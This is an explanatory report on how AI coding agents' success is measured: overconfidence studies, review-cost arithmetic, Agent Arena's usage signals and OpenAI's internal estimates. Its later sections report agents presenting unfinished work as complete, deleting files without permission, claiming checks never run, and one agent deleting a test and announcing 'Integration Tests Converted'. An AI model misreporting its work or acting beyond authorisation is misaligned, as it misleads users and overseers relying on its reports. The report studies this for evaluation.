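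The instructions may have contributed to such mistakes. They told agents to run "a simple smoke test" (a quick check that the software starts) and not to run the paper's full experiments. But they also said the user would run experiments on the machine later, so agents had reason to check that everything needed for those experiments was there. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents build a small version of the real experiment as their final check.

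### Predictions before, during and after the work

DeployBench can't provide a calibration error because a report of SUCCESS isn't a probability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for percentages. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. This agent could read the code but not run it. In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

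| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, with a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

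The predictions were too high at almost every point. Some of the work marked as failing may have been correct, because this benchmark's tests are flawed. If the error rates from Datacurve's audit applied here, each model's true success rate would be about 17 points higher than measured, but the predictions made after the work would still be 17 to 38 points too high.

The estimates also did poorly at separating successes from failures. Those made after the work had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, and none of the three values was clearly better than chance. AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work began (0.53 to 0.64), although the agent then had less information. The difference could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch can distract from the difficulty of the task. For a change to the web browser qutebrowser, the first estimate was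 a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on knowing the exact name of a setting. The agent that reviewed the finished patch found its logic sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of its chance of success fell sharply during the work and ended below its actual success rate. But they fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points on average) than on tasks that failed (38 points). Stopping an agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have ended many successful runs as well as failing ones.

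The search for bugs reduced overconfidence for all three models. It seemed to lower Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, though this too could be chance. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for both. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated that model better by rescaling its ordinary predictions to fit its actual results, which cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. AUROC stayed at 0.58 because rescaling doesn't change the order of the predictions. Stating 35% for every task would have reduced calibration error by a similar amount and given a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, better than the 0.31 of the model's best set of predictions.

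In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents working on SWE-bench Verified tasks to estimate, after every tool call, their chance of solving the task. All ten models were overconfident, and the models with a reasoning mode did no better than the others. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite with Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent look for signs of confusion in the work, which may have encouraged doubt.

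Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested could distinguish to some extent between short programming tasks they would complete and those they would fail, even before attempting them. All these studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Among these older models, greater skill didn't reliably bring better predictions, although successive Claude models became less overconfident on the short tasks.

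### Choosing which work to check

Confidence has practical value when it changes a decision, such as whether a person should review a piece of work. Suppose an undetected error costs E, a review costs R, and a reviewer finds and fixes every error. Review is worthwhile if the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of looking:

(1 − p) × E > R, or p < 1 − R/E.

If an error costs $100 and a review costs $20, a person should review any case with less than an 80% chance of success. An agent that handles 100 cases might get 57 of 60 easy ones and 20 of 40 hard ones right, or 77% overall. The total cost depends on the confidence the agent states, because the person uses it to decide which cases to review.

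| Stated confidence | Cases reviewed | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for easy cases, 50% for hard ones | 40 | 3 | $1,100 |
| 77% for every case | 100 | 0 | $2,000 |
| 99% for easy cases, 85% for hard ones | 0 | 23 | $2,300 |

The confidence figures in the first two rows are perfectly calibrated, but only those in the first row distinguish easy cases from hard ones, and using them saves $900 more than using those in the second. The figures in the last row distinguish the cases just as well, but they are so inflated that nobody reviews anything. A company that compared them with past results would find that cases rated at 85% succeed half the time, and could then cut its costs to $1,100, as in the first row.

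In this example, stated confidence helps only when a review costs between $5 and $50. Outside that range, even perfect calibration makes no difference, because at $2 it is worth checking everything and at $60 it isn't worth checking even the hard cases.

Barkan and colleagues tested a similar decision by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. Half the contracts were within the model's ability, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models generally chose sensibly given the chances of success they stated, but those chances were too high. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly because they declined more contracts. They became only slightly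 better at telling which ones they could complete.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with a coding agent on tasks that contained a silent defect, one that is easy to overlook. They rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks they failed, and their average confidence was nearly the same whether they passed or failed. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

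If reviewers catch only half of the errors, checking the 40 hard cases costs $800 and leaves 10 errors in them, plus the 3 in the easy cases. The total cost, including the remaining errors, is $2,100, so the saving compared with no review falls from $1,200 to $200.

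## Agent Arena and company records: estimating success from real use

People who use an agent leave evidence of how well it did, even if nobody grades the result. They may approve the work, complain about it, correct a mistake or give up. In June 2026 Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by this evidence. Companies that build agents also look for such evidence in their own records, and OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents finish the tasks its researchers give them.

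### How Agent Arena compares models

On Chatbot Arena, a voter compares two answers side by side. Comparing two agents this way would be tedious, since the user might have to supervise both for an hour and then inspect two websites. Agent Arena instead assigns one model at random to each session and records what happens. Users bring their own work. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research and 8.9% debugging. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls.

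The first leaderboard combined five signals. One of them concerns bash, a language for typing commands to a computer.

| Signal | Counts for the model | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | The last click is "disapprove" |
| Praise vs. complaint | Praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | It does not |
| Steerability | The user corrects the agent and accepts its fix | The user rejects the fix or gives up |
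| Bash recovery | After a faulty command, the agent soon runs one that works | It takes many more commands or gives up |
| Tool hallucination | The agent calls only tools that exist | It calls a tool that does not exist |

The top three signals depend on the user's reaction, and the other two depend on error messages and other responses from the agent's software. None of them compares the finished work with a correct answer.

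For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with one drawn at random from a baseline group, usually with equal chances for all. It calls this difference the net improvement. In simple form,

net improvement of A = average outcome with A − average of all the models' averages.

Suppose three models handle 1,000 sessions. Model A gets 500 of them and succeeds in 350 (70%), B gets 250 and succeeds in 150 (60%), and C gets 250 and succeeds in 125 (50%). The average of the three rates is 60%, so A's net improvement is +10 points, B's is 0 and C's is −10. The success rate over all 1,000 sessions is higher, at 62.5%, only because A handled half of them. Arena's formula corrects for this by giving more weight to sessions whose model was less likely to be chosen. Here a session with B counts twice as much as one with A.

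Because assignment is random, as in an A/B test, a large difference between A and B is an effect of the model. With these numbers, A leads B by 10 points, give or take about 7. Differences between agents' merge rates on GitHub may have other causes, because programmers there choose their own agents.

Net improvement is a relative score, so it depends on which other models are included. If a fourth model joins with a success rate of 80% and the baseline still weights all models equally, the average rises to 65% and A's net improvement halves to +5, even though A's success rate has not changed. A company that wants to know how often an agent succeeds needs the success rate, not just the net improvement.

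Arena calculates the five signals separately and averages them to produce the main ranking. Averaging them is a statistical choice, but also a judgment about how much each signal should matter. An invented tool name that the agent corrects a second later may not affect the user at all, while a wrong figure in a financial report may do serious harm, and no user will complain about it until somebody notices it.

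### Scores that ignored mistakes avoided

Two of the original signals looked only at sessions in which something had gone wrong, and Arena has since replaced both definitions.

Steerability measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Suppose users correct model A in 10 of 100 tasks and accept its fix in 7, and correct model B in 40 of 100 tasks and accept its fix in 32. B scores 80% and A scores 70%, even though B leaves eight tasks unrepaired and A only three. Random assignment gave both models comparable tasks, but the score excluded the 90 in which A needed no correction. On 30 September, Arena began to judge every assistant turn it can assess, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections still count for more than a single correction that the agent resolves at once.

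Bash recovery had the same fault and others. Its rules sometimes treated a correct test or an empty search as an error, and they missed errors hidden inside longer commands. Any successful command after a failure counted as a recovery, even if the two were unrelated. On 12 October Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability and began to measure failures per command. A language model judged whether each command had failed and why, and many models' scores shifted.

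The new measure can be gamed too. An agent that makes 5 errors in 50 commands has a failure rate of 10%, but it could halve that rate by adding 50 trivial commands that succeed. The measure also depends on a model judge. In separate research, Arena found that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Deciding whether a command failed leaves less room for favouritism than choosing the better essay, but the judge's verdicts on models from its own developer would still be worth checking.

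On 18 November Arena updated the signals and their definitions again and introduced the Agent Arena Index. A June score is therefore comparable with a December one only if Arena has recalculated the June score. Arena promised to publish such recalculations after the September and October changes.

### When only some users click

Many users never press "approve" or "disapprove", and Arena did not say in its launch post how many do. Whether people click probably depends on what the agent gave them, so the missing responses may bias the results as well as make them less precise. Random assignment can't correct this bias, because users decide whether to click after the assignment.

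In an invented example, two models, A and B, do equally good work. When the work is right, 20% of users approve. A's failures look like finished work, so only 10% of users notice and disapprove. B's failures are obvious, so 30% disapprove.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done properly | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Approvals | 120 | 120 |
| Disapprovals | 40 | 120 |
| Approvals as a share of clicks | 75% | 50% |

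A leads by 25 points because its mistakes are harder to see. If another 40 users approve wrong work by A, A's score rises to 80%. Wen and colleagues found that paid evaluators also approve wrong work when the mistakes are hard to see.

Arena could report approvals as a share of all tasks, including those without a click. A and B would then tie at 12%. The tie would correctly reflect their relative quality, but 12% would be a useless estimate of how often they succeed. Disapprovals would still favour A, at 4% against 12% for B. To find out how often the work was right, Arena would need experts to grade a random sample of all tasks.

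Praise has similar problems, and some people thank an agent out of habit. Complaints are probably more informative, but the absence of a complaint is only weak evidence that the agent succeeded.

### Incomplete work presented as complete

Arena's records show why a user's approval does not prove that the agent succeeded. When a user's opening request has several parts, agents usually cover all of them, and when they fail, they typically leave one unfinished. Less often, an agent presents the whole job as done when it could have disclosed the unfinished part, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may well click "approve", and Arena then records the task as a confirmed success.

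In October 2026 Arena added a separate leaderboard for failures of this kind, the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Alignment here means acting as the user intends. The index covers actions the user didn't authorise, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. Arena reports that newer generations of models do better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

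*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an independent study of 8,600 real programming sessions, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent had to update a set of tests. It couldn't convert one test, so it deleted it and then announced "Integration Tests Converted ✅". In its private reasoning, the agent mentioned the deleted test but concluded that "most of the core functionality remains intact".

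Two percent is far lower than the rate in DeployBench, where about half of the reports of success were wrong, but Zhang counted only severe misrepresentation. An agent can misjudge its work without misrepresenting what it did. The strongest models in DeployBench ran real but inadequate tests, so searching their records for checks that never took place would have found nothing. Session records are good evidence of whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run, but they are poor evidence that the tests were enough.

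### Different work and different costs

Usage records can also show which model suits which job. In August 2026, Arena divided its agent leaderboard into three overlapping categories, based on more than 1.7 million sessions. Work, which includes documents, professional research and planning, covered 69.1% of tasks. Chat covered 39.0% and Code 38.8%.

Claude Opus 5 at its "high" setting ranked first overall and for Work, but GPT-5.6 Sol led for Code, and Opus 5 at its "max" setting led for Chat. The older Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall and third for Chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did respectably on Code but ranked more than twenty places lower on Chat. These models are no longer the newest, but buyers choosing among their successors face the same difficulty, because the overall winner may not be the best choice for writing software.

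Records of use also include costs that can't be predicted from a price list. Suppose one model charges $1 per million tokens and needs three million for a task, while another charges $2 and needs one million. The first costs $3 per task and the second costs $2. Arena found that some models with lower listed prices cost more in practice because they take more steps or users need more turns to get what they want.

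An agent rereads the earlier conversation as it works, so later tasks in a long session cost more. Users tend to stay longer with models they like, which would make those models look more expensive. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks in a session. This is sensible for comparing models, but it leaves out much of the long, costly work for which a company may most want an estimate. The cost figure also excludes the user's time, which can easily cost more than the tokens.

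### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI knows more about what its users were trying to do, because they are its own staff. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company judged success. An "agentic classifier", a model that investigates each case, looked for evidence of how the task had turned out. OpenAI grouped tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

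The company published newer figures in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour group without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

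Finishing without help is a stricter standard than succeeding. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that over 70% of those tasks eventually succeeded. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate on the more difficult code. If the 25% counts only unaided work, as the main figures do, some of that 75% is work that agents finished after a person stepped in.

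Leaving out uncertain cases can move the result in either direction. Suppose the classifier labels 100 tasks as 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 undecided. The reported success rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. There is some reason to suspect that the undecided cases include many failures, because a subtly flawed analysis may not leave clear evidence of failure, as a crash does.

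A change in the mix of tasks could also account for part of the rise since March. If 30% of the tasks in a group are monitoring and 70% are the harder kind of coding, the rates of 79% and 25% give an average of 41%. If monitoring grows to 60%, the average rises to 57% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI reported a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. Sorting tasks by estimated human time doesn't remove this problem, because two jobs that take a person three hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Still, only a very large shift in the mix could explain a doubling, so real improvement is more likely to be the main cause.

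Some of OpenAI's other evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and the company knew of no other channel run by people where those requests had gone instead. One team stopped holding sessions to help with experiments after attendance fell. The researchers presumably found help elsewhere, but this shows only that agents can solve technical problems, and is little evidence of whether the resulting research is good.

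Counts of use are weaker evidence of success. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) analyses records from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start and middle of 2026. This shows growing ambition, and perhaps growing trust, but the agent may not have returned usable work. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, but this also measures use rather than success.

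### What outsiders can't check

The estimated success rates depend heavily on the classifier's error rates, which outsiders can't estimate without access to the tasks. If the classifier passes 20% of failed tasks and fails 10% of successful ones, correcting for those errors changes the measured rates of 23% and 46% to about 4% and 37%. If it passes only 5% of failed tasks but fails 30% of successful ones, the corrected rates are about 28% and 63%. Success rises in both cases, so we can be fairly confident in the upward trend as long as the error rates stay the same. They may not, because newer agents could write more persuasive accounts of failed work.

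The companies also have an interest in the results. OpenAI's estimates support its announcement that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Arena sells evaluation services to the developers it ranks. It also promotes its own product, Max, which passes each request to a suitable model, and claims that Max matches the leading models on Agent Arena at 37% lower cost.

Publishing the sessions would settle many of these questions, but the sessions contain users' private files and companies' unreleased research. An outside evaluator could instead grade a random sample in confidence and publish how often the classifier was wrong. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a precedent for such access, although it was published with redactions.
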